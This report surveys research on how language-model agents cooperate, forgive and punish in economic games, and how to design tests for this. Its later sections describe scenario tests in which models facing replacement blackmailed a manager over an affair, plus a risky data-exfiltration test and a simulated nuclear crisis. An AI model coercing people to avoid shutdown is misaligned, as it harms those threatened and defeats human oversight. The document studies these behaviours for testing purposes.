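Answering one defection with endless defection does harm only if players sometimes defect by accident. Software agents do, for example when a message fails to arrive or when they act on a wrong result from a tool. If two GRIM players each play D by mistake in 1% of rounds, neither slips in a given round with probability 0.99 × 0.99. The first slip ends cooperation for good, so cooperation survives 50 rounds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. With the error rate that Fudenberg and colleagues used for their human players, one move in eight, only 26% of such pairs would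 still be cooperating after five rounds.

We can also use the strategies in Pal and colleagues' table to calculate how long two copies of the same model would take to recover from one slip, if neither slips again. With two copies of GPT-5, the victim of the slip defects in the next round. The copy that slipped cooperates in that round with probability 0.54, in which case the two have swapped roles and the process repeats. With probability 0.46 it defects too, and after mutual defection both return to cooperation. The average number of rounds until both cooperate again, N, satisfies N = 0.46 × 2 + 0.54 × (1 + N), so N is about 3.2. The same method gives about 4 rounds for two copies of Llama and between 9 and 10 for two copies of Gemini.

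Two copies of GPT-4o never recover from a slip. Neither do two copies of Claude, which may be surprising given the previous table. Like any two Forgiver players, they take turns defecting until another slip breaks the pattern. Claude's strategy needs a partner that doesn't retaliate in turn. GPT-5 gets out of the loop because its response is partly random. Anyone who plans to deploy many copies of one model that will deal with each other should therefore test the model against itself, with added slips, as well as against a forgiving script.

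### Repair after a defection

Outside these games, a cheated agent would usually hear from the other side before its next move. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) added that step. It kept Pal and colleagues' method of telling the model how the last round went, but used newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Outcomes were penalties, so lower was better. Two copies of the same model each decided whether to apologise, with a message of up to 30 words, then read the other's message before choosing a move. In most runs, the models were also given a made-up earlier round. In a separate experiment, an agent that apologised could take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation.

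The revealing case is the one in which one copy has defected on the other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised for it, and then cooperated in 96% and 99% of cases. Claude apologised less consistently, but its apologies carried information, since it cooperated in about 73% of cases after apologising and 41% after not apologising. Mistral apologised freely and then cooperated in only about 48%. How the cheated copy responded depended heavily on the model:

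| Model | Cheated copy cooperates after an apology in words | Trials in which the defector paid compensation | Cheated copy cooperates after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 14 of 30 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

Gemini shows the same contrast within the compensation experiment. All eight cheated copies that received a payment cooperated. Of the 22 that received only an apology, 18 retaliated by defecting, although the copies that had apologised went on to cooperate every time. However, the models chose when to pay, so, as Ufeoshi and colleagues point out, such comparisons can't show that payment caused the cooperation. Assigning compensation at random would test whether it did.

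Across the compensation experiment, copies whose partner had just defected against them defected next in 59 of 60 cases for Mistral, 39 of 60 for Gemini, 28 of 60 for Claude and 2 of 60 for GPT-5.5. When Mistral had cooperated and its partner had defected, it apologised in all 30 trials and said that it wanted to rebuild trust, but then defected in all 30, though its partner cooperated in 21 of them.

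Some of these defections may come from confusion. Option A meant defection, yet in several messages Claude and Mistral proposed that both sides play Option A to cooperate. In the compensation experiment, Claude apologised in 13 trials where it had done nothing wrong, and all 13 ended in mutual defection. One of the three penalty schemes, the "harsh" one, also breaks the payoff rule given earlier. Under it, each side loses 5 points from mutual cooperation and also loses 5 on average if they take turns exploiting each other, so proposing to take turns isn't unreasonable. In the version without compensation, Claude apologised after mutual cooperation only under that scheme. Before counting a defection as retaliation, a tester should ask the model what payoffs result from each pair of moves, and drop or separate the runs in which it gets this wrong.

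### How such tests go wrong

The most obvious hazard is the wording of the prompt. Pal and colleagues repeated their experiment with one extra sentence at a time. With "Try to get more points than the other agent", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each defected in all 250 of their answers, and GPT-5 defected in all but two. Only Llama still cooperated until the other side defected. A tester who looked only at the replies to a defection would think the other four models always retaliated, as they had before. Comparing p_CC with p_CD shows that they had stopped retaliating, because they defected whatever the other player did.

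Friendlier sentences have less predictable effects. This table gives the number of times in 50 that each model cooperated straight after the other player had defected on it:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 0 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
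| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| "Be a saint" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When asked to be fair, Gemini let defections pass, while Claude retaliated. Llama, the only model that sometimes let a defection pass under the plain prompt, retaliated every time when asked to be a saint. Adding the apparently empty phrase "Play like a pro" cut Claude's p_DC from 1.00 to 0.10, so its expected retaliation for a single defection lasts ten rounds instead of one.

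The effect of a phrase also does not carry over from one set-up to another. "Maximize your own number of points" made GPT-4o defect almost constantly in these experiments. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score, and GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87% of its moves at the same payoffs. The models and the prompts both differed, so either might be the reason. It is sensible to test several wordings, including the one the agent will be used with, and report how much the results vary.

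Details that look purely technical can matter as much. Llama changed from a forgiving player into GRIM when the prompt gave a chance of the game ending, whether that chance was 1% or 50%. GPT-5 responded more as theory suggests, with p_DC at 0.86 when the chance of ending was 1% and 0.18 when it was 50%. For Gemini and GPT-4o, two tables in the paper's supplement give different figures for the same experiment, so those figures are best not used. In another set of trials, Pal and colleagues raised the gain from defecting in nine steps. Claude's answers did not change, GPT-5's p_DC fell from 0.64 to 0.22, and Llama's willingness to forgive a defection varied between 10% and 86% with no clear pattern.

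In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh and colleagues (2025) had models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o play ten-round games with prompts in English and in Vietnamese. According to Pal and colleagues, the strategies that the software recognised in the models' play depended strongly on the language.

A subtler problem is that a model may recognise the game from its pretraining data, even if the moves are renamed. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 appears in a great many texts, usually beside a recommendation of tit-for-tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and random opponents make recall of little use, and that the models' written reasons affect their play. That is some evidence, but a game with a 10% chance of ending is itself a textbook case. It is hard to tell whether GPT-4o plays GRIM because of a disposition that would also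 appear in a dispute over an invoice, or because its training data described GRIM. Unusual payoffs help a little, and so does disguising the game as something else, such as a delivery schedule between two firms. If the model retaliates in the textbook version but not in the disguised one, the textbook version is a poor guide to how it behaves at work.

Finally, results go out of date quickly. People still quote the finding that GPT-4 never forgives, which describes a 2023 model in a game with a known ending. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers almost 827,000 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played much alike in games of competition and coordination, but their willingness to cooperate differed between developers and between model generations. *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented in 2026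 at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas they play only once, whether or not they reason at length first. Four of Pal and colleagues' five models mostly defected too when the prompt ruled out any further round, while Llama cooperated in all 50 trials. A single-round test therefore reveals little about how a model treats a partner it expects to meet again.

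Newer models can play the repeated game well. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, language-model agents did about as well as the best of 240 scripted strategies, and in some cases better. But a version's skill is little guide to how it treats a player who has just defected on it. GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials after the other player defected, while GPT-5.5 did so in only 2 of 60. However, GPT-5.5 had received an apology, and usually compensation too, so these results can't establish whether the model has become more forgiving. Testing that would require giving both versions the same prompts.

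## Testing whether an agent will pay to punish

Withdrawing cooperation, whether at work or in the prisoner's dilemma, is a weak test of whether an agent will punish at a loss, because it can also serve the agent's own interest. A purchasing agent that stops dealing with a supplier who never delivers is saving its owner money. Self-interest can't explain why an agent would give up 6 points to take 30 from a player it will never meet again, since it gets nothing back. Such a punishment shows that the agent will retaliate at a loss, but it doesn't prove vengefulness, because the agent may be trying to protect other people.

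### Choices that shape the result

The tester has to decide whether the agent is a victim responding to its own loss or an onlooker who has neither lost nor gained. People punish more reliably as victims, so the two roles need separate human baselines.

The price of punishing should start at zero and rise until the agent stops punishing. The punishment rate at zero shows how readily the agent harms someone for free, and the change in that rate as the price rises shows whether the price affects its decision. It helps to report the price both per point removed and as a share of what the punisher holds, because paying 6 points out of 100 is a different decision from paying 6 out of 10.

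The test should also vary how unfair the split is. It should include an equal split and one that favours the recipient, since an agent that punishes either one is not responding to a wrong.

In a repeated game, a selfish player may punish because doing so can make the other player more likely to cooperate later. Suppose the punisher gives up c points to raise the other player's chance of cooperating in each later round by q, and gains b points each time the other player cooperates. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the punisher can expect to get back qbδ/(1−δ) points. With δ = 0.75, b = 3 and q = 0.2, that is 1.8 points, so a selfish player would give up 1 point to punish but not 2. In a one-shot game the expected return is zero, so a selfish player would not give up any points to punish.

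Asking the agent how it feels about what happened can greatly increase how much it punishes, so it is safer to run the test both with and without the question.

### Refusing a bad offer

The ultimatum game was the first of these tests that researchers tried on language models. In 2023 Aher and colleagues simulated responders with eight early OpenAI models. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of the eight judged offers as people do, treating half the sum or more as fair and a tenth or less as unfair.

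In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) later compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. They told each model that a partner with 100 points would offer it a share, and asked for the smallest offer it would accept. They repeated this 100 times per model. The averages and spreads of the answers limit the possible rejection rates but don't give them directly. For example, if more than half of a model's answers had been above 20, the average would have been above 10.

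| Model | Average minimum offer | Standard deviation | Share of answers that would refuse 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 11.8 | At most about 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8 | 14.2 | At most about 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 3.6 | At most about 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6 | 8.8 | At most about 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 11.5 | At most about 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 3.4 | At least about 23% |

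People in rich countries refuse offers below 20% about half the time. Most of these models are therefore at least as willing as people to accept a poor offer, and some are clearly more willing. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, which by the same kind of calculation would refuse an offer of 10 points at least nine times out of ten. However, a model that names its minimum in advance might respond differently when it actually receives a bad offer.

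Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, was even more accepting and took almost any positive offer. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had it respond to whole-number offers from pots of 2 to 10 units, 100 times for each set-up. They summarised its answers with a standard formula in which a responder who gets x while the proposer keeps y values the deal at x − α(y − x), where α measures how much the responder dislikes getting less than the proposer. A responder refuses any share of the pot below α/(1 + 2α), so the human α values they cite, 0.6 to 1.0, imply refusing offers below 27 to 33%.

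The α estimate for Gemma, 0.454, implies that it refuses offers below 24% of the pot, which is hard to reconcile with its accepting almost any offer. Small pots probably explain the discrepancy. In a pot of 4, the lowest positive offer is already 25%, and the method assigns an α of 0.5 to a responder who accepts it, even if that responder would have accepted far less. A pot of 100 avoids this problem.

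Rejection rates by offer size are scarce for 2025 models and scarcer for 2026 models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) has the right design, testing every unfair whole-number offer across several pot sizes, but it focuses on mood. Inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject offers more often, as earlier experiments had found with people. The researchers suggest this may be because the game and its emotional effects are so well documented in training data. Affonso tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but gives figures for their offers rather than their rejections. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the sum, close to the human average of 40% across 37 studies, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. A model might offer half out of fairness or to avoid rejection, so a tester can't infer from its offers how it would respond to a low one.

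Refusing a bad offer is not necessarily a fault in an agent. Participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) judged it equally appropriate for a model or a person to refuse on someone's behalf.

### Punishing as an onlooker

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared models and people as third-party punishers. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini, and two DeepSeek models, V3 and the reasoning model R1. They ran 1,017 agents on each model, 4,068 in all. Each agent's persona prompt described one of the human participants by age, gender and scores on five psychological scales, including measures of sensitivity to injustice and symptoms of depression. The human participants were 1,159 adults, 1,017 in the main study and 142 in a follow-up.

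In each round, the onlooker learned how one of two players had split 30 points the pair had earned together. The split was either 15:15 or favoured the player who made it, from 16:14 to 20:10. The onlooker held 10 points and could pay that round's price, between 0 and 9 points, to reduce the splitter's earnings to zero. The six splits and ten prices made 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players. Onlookers rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, each on a scale from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after deciding whether to pay.

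All four models punished more often than people. Liu and colleagues report this as odds, the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing. The odds were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for R1. In a case where 30% of people punish, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 94% and R1 about 95%. V3's estimate is too extreme to give a sensible ratio, probably because its answers hardly varied.

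People punished more as the split became more uneven, whereas the models accepted 15:15 but punished 16:14 at a high rate that stayed about the same up to 20:10.

A wish for equal shares can't easily explain punishing a 16:14 split, because the punishment takes all 16 points from the splitter and leaves the other player with 14, widening the gap from 2 points to 14. At 20:10, the gap is 10 points with or without punishment. The models behaved as if they were enforcing a rule against uneven splits, however small the breach. The punishment was all-or-nothing, so they couldn't impose a small fine for a small offence, but people faced the same limit and still punished small offences less often.

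Among people, the odds of punishing fell by a little more than half for each increase of about 3 points in the price. The price generally had less effect on the models, and GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose.

Liu and colleagues measured how far each agent's weighing of emotion and price was from the human pattern. The average distance was 4.7 for o3-mini, 5.9 for R1, 8.9 for V3 and 19.0 for GPT-3.5, so the two reasoning models weighed these factors most like people. R1 still punished more often than GPT-3.5, so its overall punishment rate was further from the human rate.

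### What a request to report feelings does

Except for GPT-3.5, the models' emotion ratings predicted their punishments better than people's ratings predicted theirs. After unfair splits, the correlation between pleasantness and punishing was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1 and −0.44 for V3, against −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. As punishment became more expensive, the part of unfairness's effect that was mediated by emotion shrank in people but grew in the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1.

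A model could produce this correlation just by writing a rating and a decision that fit together. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the same 60 rounds without asking the models about their emotions. Their estimates imply that the emotion questions roughly doubled the odds of punishing for people and for o3-mini, and raised them about fivefold for R1, elevenfold for V3 and more than a hundredfold for GPT-3.5. When asked about their emotions, the models also punished slight unfairness more and responded less to the price of punishing.

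The figures for people come from a different game, in which 76 people saw splits that gave the other player 10 to 23% of the money, while the models saw splits that gave the other player at least a third. People also always played five rounds without the questions before the rounds with them, so they may have punished more in the later rounds partly because they were growing irritated. A control group of 66 people solved small sums instead of rating their emotions, and their punishment did not change. Liu and colleagues report this control's result only for people, so it remains possible that any extra question before the decision would have had some effect on the models.

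They interpret the result as evidence that the models use something like an emotional state to decide. A simpler reading is that the model infers from a question about feelings that the scene ought to be upsetting, and writes a decision to match. Deciding between these readings requires evidence from inside the model. On either reading, a tester can't treat an agent that has just described its anger as equivalent to one that hasn't.

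### Punishing as a victim

Li and Shirado tested the model as a victim and as an onlooker. In both roles, it could give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the offender, a low rate compared with the human experiments. In the victim version, both players started with 100 points, and the model read that it had given its partner 50 points, which were doubled, while the partner had given nothing. In the onlooker version, one player took from another, gaining 30 points while the victim lost 50. Each version was a single encounter, with no persona and no questions about feelings. The figures are punishments per 100 trials.

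| Model | As victim | As onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

GPT-4o almost always punished on someone else's behalf and rarely on its own, the reverse of what people do. It might have learned to defend others and overlook offences against itself. But the offences also differed. As an onlooker it saw a player take points from someone, while as a victim it had a partner who merely failed to give. Many people consider taking worse than not giving, and a model trained on their writing may well do the same. A proper comparison of the two roles would use the same offence in both.

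Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time, but this may not show that it is willing to punish. Li and Shirado's prompts listed punishment as Option A, the same position cooperation had in their cooperation games. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in at least 96 of 100 trials in all four games that offered two options. It may be both cooperative and punitive, or it may just favour the first option. The prompts never described a partner who had behaved well. Adding that case or swapping the options would show which explanation is right.

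### Groups that can fine their members

Group games also raise the question of who will pay to keep order. In *Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had several generations of agents play a donor game, in which players decide how much to give each other. They showed that repeated play, combined with selection between generations, can produce social norms among agents.

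*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested punishment more directly, with a design economists had used with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions, and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions grew by 60% and the group shared them equally. Members of the group with sanctions then received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment removed 3.

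In a full group of seven, an agent gains about 15 tokens by contributing nothing. The other six could cancel that gain with one punishment token each, but they rarely tried to.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 0% |
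| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had one run each because of the expense, and the others had five.

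People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence at all. The table can't show whether they do, because the amount of punishment depends on how many offenders there are. Llama's groups contained no free-riders, so its agents had little reason to punish anyone. The ratio of punishments to rewards also doesn't show how often agents used either one. A group with six punishments and ten rewards in a whole game has the same ratio as one with sixty and a hundred.

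The way rewards work may partly explain the difference. A reward moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. An agent that cares about the group's wealth should prefer rewards, though people had the same options and mostly didn't choose them.

The agents also gave reasons for their decisions, and GPT-4o sorted these reasons into 15 categories. One category covered avoiding retaliation, but none covered wanting revenge. If an agent had punished out of resentment, its reason would have fallen under "moral considerations" or "psychological factors".

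### Punishing the generous

In human groups, some people punish generous contributors, often in revenge for punishment they received. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this behavior in language models. The paper is a draft and the models are small, but most tests of punishment don't examine this question. Teo had six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, play the four-player game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in sixteen cities. The targeting figures show how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed, so a positive number means that generous players were punished more.

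| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Targeting, all rounds | Targeting, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them slightly at every size. Three of the six model sizes punished generous players more than stingy ones, and only the largest clearly targeted stingy players.

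Teo argues that this was not revenge, because punishment received in one round had almost no correlation with punishment given in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12), and the pattern was present in round 1, before anyone had been punished. The round 1 argument fails for the 7-billion-parameter model, which at first punished low contributors more. The correlation is also weak evidence, because the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only what each member contributed in the current round, and a model can't take revenge for a punishment its prompt doesn't mention. The software also recorded any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment. Such errors tend to pull correlations towards zero, though Teo considers the effect here small.

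Calling the sanction a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" had no consistent effect on contributions, which suggests "punishment" is not an especially loaded word for these models.

### Whether reasoning makes models less punitive

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces punishment as well as cooperation. Their OpenAI and Google models fit that conclusion in all three punishment games, but their DeepSeek and Anthropic models do not. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less than its ordinary model when it was the victim, but more when it was an onlooker and in the ultimatum game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern with extended thinking on. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning made models behave more like people and respond more to the price of punishing. In the group game, by contrast, o3-mini used more punishment relative to reward as its reasoning effort increased.

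The experiments differ in several ways that might account for this:

| | Li and Shirado | Liu and colleagues | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of punishing | 6 points to remove 30 | 0 to 9 of the onlooker's 10 points to remove everything | 1 token to remove 3 |
| Other ways to respond | Do nothing | Do nothing | Reward others, or leave the group |
| Repeated | No | No | 15 rounds |
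| Prompt | Rules only | Rules, persona and emotion questions | Rules and recent history |
| Measure | Share of trials | Odds compared with people | Punishments per reward |

Price is one possible explanation. A model that works through the payoffs should punish less when punishing is expensive, and Liu and colleagues charged up to nine-tenths of what the onlooker held. But o1 punished less than GPT-4o even at Li and Shirado's low price, so price can't be the whole explanation. The measure may also matter, since a reasoning model that rarely punishes but even more rarely rewards would have a high ratio of punishments to rewards. GPT-3.5 is also a year older than o3-mini, so some of the contrast between them may come from changes in training other than reasoning.

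The two cleanest comparisons vary the reasoning setting within one model. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished more in some results and less in others. Results at three effort levels suggest that o3-mini punishes more at higher effort, though the highest level was run only once. On this evidence, a tester can't predict whether an agent will punish more or less just from knowing that it is a reasoning model. It makes sense to test an agent at the reasoning setting it will use, and if possible at one other.

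The newest model tested in these punishment experiments is the May 2025 version of R1. Cooperation has changed sharply between model generations, so punishment may have changed too.

### Making the price and the numbers mean something

Points in a game are worth nothing to a model. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) tries to solve this by telling the responder in an ultimatum game that its tokens "have real monetary value", but the model still receives no money. The people in Liu and colleagues' main study punished less when it cost them money, even though they could lose at most 0.09 yuan a round, about one US cent. A better test for an agent would make punishment use up something the agent needs for its task. A purchasing agent might have a budget that just covers its order, so that every dollar spent on hurting a supplier leaves part of the order unfilled.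 If punishment stays level as the price of punishing rises, the agent either doesn't care about the cost or hasn't understood it. Asking it to state the consequences of each option will show which.

Persona prompts are useful for simulating people but less useful for testing an agent that will run without a persona. Liu and colleagues found that agents with personas behaved more like people than agents without them. In Ou and colleagues' trust games, telling a model to play a selfish or an unselfish person changed its behaviour more than switching to another developer's model did.

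Many runs of one model are also a poor substitute for many human participants. Liu and colleagues collected 61,020 decisions from each of four models, so their estimates are precise for those models under one set of instructions. A different wording could shift the estimates much further than the error bars suggest. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models with records of human choices and found that general-purpose models understate how much people differ from one another.

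For a fixed number of runs, a tester learns more by adding new wordings of the prompt than by repeating the same ones. If a tester runs each of k versions m times, and differences between versions account for a share r of the variation in the answers, a standard formula shows that the km runs carry as much information as km/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, a thousand runs split across 10 versions carry as much information as about 48 independent runs. The same thousand runs split across 50 versions carry as much as about 208.

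Antisocial punishment needs a separate test, with rounds in which the other player has behaved well. Li and Shirado had no such rounds, and Liu and colleagues had equal splits but none in which the splitter took the smaller share. A 14:16 split, in which the splitter keeps 1 point less than an equal share, would fill this gap, as would a partner who gave when the model did.

Testing for counter-punishment, in which an agent punishes whoever punished it, takes one more stage. The agent first commits a small offence, or learns that it has. It then learns who punished it and by how much, and can pay to punish them back. In one control, the agent is punished without having done anything wrong. In another, a computer imposes the same loss at random. An agent that spends much more on hurting its punisher than it spends on punishment after a random loss is retaliating. Testers who plan to let agents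 fine one another should check for this first, because two such agents could keep punishing each other until their budgets ran out.

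## Testing agents in realistic conflicts and investigating real incidents

A player in a laboratory game can hurt someone only in the ways the experimenter has provided, such as spending one token to remove three of another player's. An agent with an email account and a web browser isn't limited to a fixed set of actions. It can complain to a supplier's customers, post a review, cancel an order or delete a shared file, and its owner may not have anticipated any of these.

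Games also leave out much of what makes a grievance matter at work. Players are usually anonymous, whereas a public accusation can affect a named person for years. An agent that reads a company's mail may know private facts, such as which manager is having an affair, while a responder in an ultimatum game knows only the offer. A deployed agent also works under instructions from an operator, the person or firm running it, instead of a few lines of game rules. If the operator has told it never to back down, a harsh reply may be obedience rather than retaliation.

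### Building a scenario test

A scenario test puts the agent into a simulated job, with tools that appear to work, and lets it act. The scenario needs someone who wrongs or threatens the agent, a way for the agent to harm that person, and a harmless alternative. The tester also needs an otherwise identical control run in which nobody has wronged or threatened the agent.

Suppose an agent buys parts for a small manufacturer. It reads an email showing that a supplier's sales manager took its deposit and then sold the reserved parts to a competitor. The agent also has an old complaint about the manager's expense claims, its owner's address and a list of other suppliers. In the control run, a warehouse fire destroyed the parts, and the other files are identical. If the agent forwards the complaint to the manager's employer as often after the fire as after the sale to the competitor, it isn't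 retaliating. It may simply report anything that looks like misconduct.

Test designers can easily forget to give the agent an alternative to retaliating. If it can't contact its owner, find another supplier or let the matter drop, the test shows how it behaves when it has no other option, which is a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary work.

Harmful acts may be rare in both versions, so the test needs more runs than a game does. Suppose the agent harms the manager in 6 of 50 runs with the grievance and 1 of 50 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. With the same rates over 200 runs of each version (24 against 4), that would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The tester should also decide before the first run what counts as harm, including borderline cases such as a stiff email to the manager's boss, so that the results don't influence the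 decision.

Besides the usual record of a game, the log should contain every file the agent reads at each step, since some agents can rewrite their own instructions. It should also record the model in use at each step, each tool call and its result, every message from a human, and the times in a single time zone. The action the agent chose and the action the software carried out should be logged separately, because they can differ.

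Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and an agent's behaviour in one may not carry over to another. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, used software to expand a list of motives and risky actions into stories with tools and a memory, and to filter out duplicates and poor examples. A language model then judged what the agent reasoned and did, and people checked its judgments. None of the stories contains a harmful request. In one, an agent summarising hospital records under time pressure can send patient files to an outside server.

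Risky choices were common across the 21 models that Chen and colleagues tested. The agent's persona and whether the prompt presented the situation as real made a large difference, while settings such as temperature made little. Testers should therefore vary both the persona and whether the situation is presented as real.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish three sources of harm. In misuse, someone gives the agent harmful instructions or content. In malfunction, the agent or the software around it fails. In misalignment, a working agent with innocent input chooses a harmful action anyway. Revenge by an agent would be misalignment, so anyone who suspects it has to rule out misuse and malfunction.

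### A model that learns it will be replaced

The best-known scenario test involves blackmail. Anthropic described it in the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model often threatened to expose engineers it believed were planning to shut it down. In June 2025, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers.

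Each model worked for an invented company, had a business goal, and could read and send email. Some messages revealed that a manager was about to replace it, and others revealed that the same manager was having an affair. The set-up discouraged the model from raising the threat with its human colleagues. Fortune (2025) gives these blackmail rates:

| Model | Runs ending in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
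| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These figures come from a text-only version of the test, and The Decoder adds that Anthropic had tailored the scenarios to its own models. The figures also rest on essentially one story, from which the designers had removed the easiest harmless response. They show that models from five developers could all be brought to blackmail someone, but not how often an agent in an ordinary office would do it.

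Anthropic found far less blackmail in control runs without the threat of replacement or a conflict over goals, so the threat mattered and the models were not simply misusing any secret they came across. But a response to a threat is not always retaliation. heise online's *Study*, a translated news report, paraphrases one message, which offered to keep the affair confidential if the manager cancelled the deletion and threatened that the board and others would receive detailed documentation of it if he went ahead.

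That is coercion, because the model offers to do no harm if it gets what it wants. An agent bent on revenge would have little reason to offer the manager a way to avoid harm. The model seems to be trying to preserve itself, though it could also be protecting its business goal, which it can't pursue once it is switched off. A tester can distinguish these motives by promising the model that its replacement will pursue the same goal. A model that cares only about the goal should then stop objecting.

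Retaliation would show up only if the scenario continued after the threat. In one continuation, the manager ignores the threat and the model has one turn left, but the deletion is now irreversible, so sending the documents can no longer save it. In another, the manager gives in, and the tester sees whether the model keeps its side of the bargain. In some runs, the deletion should also become final before the model has threatened anyone, because a model may carry out a threat merely to be consistent with what it has already written. Researchers have also changed the blackmail rate by steering anger inside a model, and the next section covers that experiment with the evidence on motives.

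Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models rarely or never resort to blackmail in this scenario. That is encouraging, but the scenario is now famous, and newer models may recognise it, as they may recognise the prisoner's dilemma. Tests on new scenarios with the same structure would provide better evidence.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

The manager in the blackmail story can't retaliate, but in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models threatened and attacked each other over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

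Each turn, both leaders chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores, from −95 to 1,000, that Payne used to rank them. Each leader also announced an intended action but could take a different one. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a harsher one and told only the player who had chosen it.

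Threats usually did not make the other side back off. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, including alerts and warnings as well as strikes, and the opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. The opponent de-escalated after 18% of actions at or above the tactical level, where leaders use battlefield nuclear weapons. (Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25% for tactical strikes, but the paper's breakdown is more precise.) In the remaining cases, the opponent either stayed at the same level or escalated, though Payne describes counter-escalation as the typical response.

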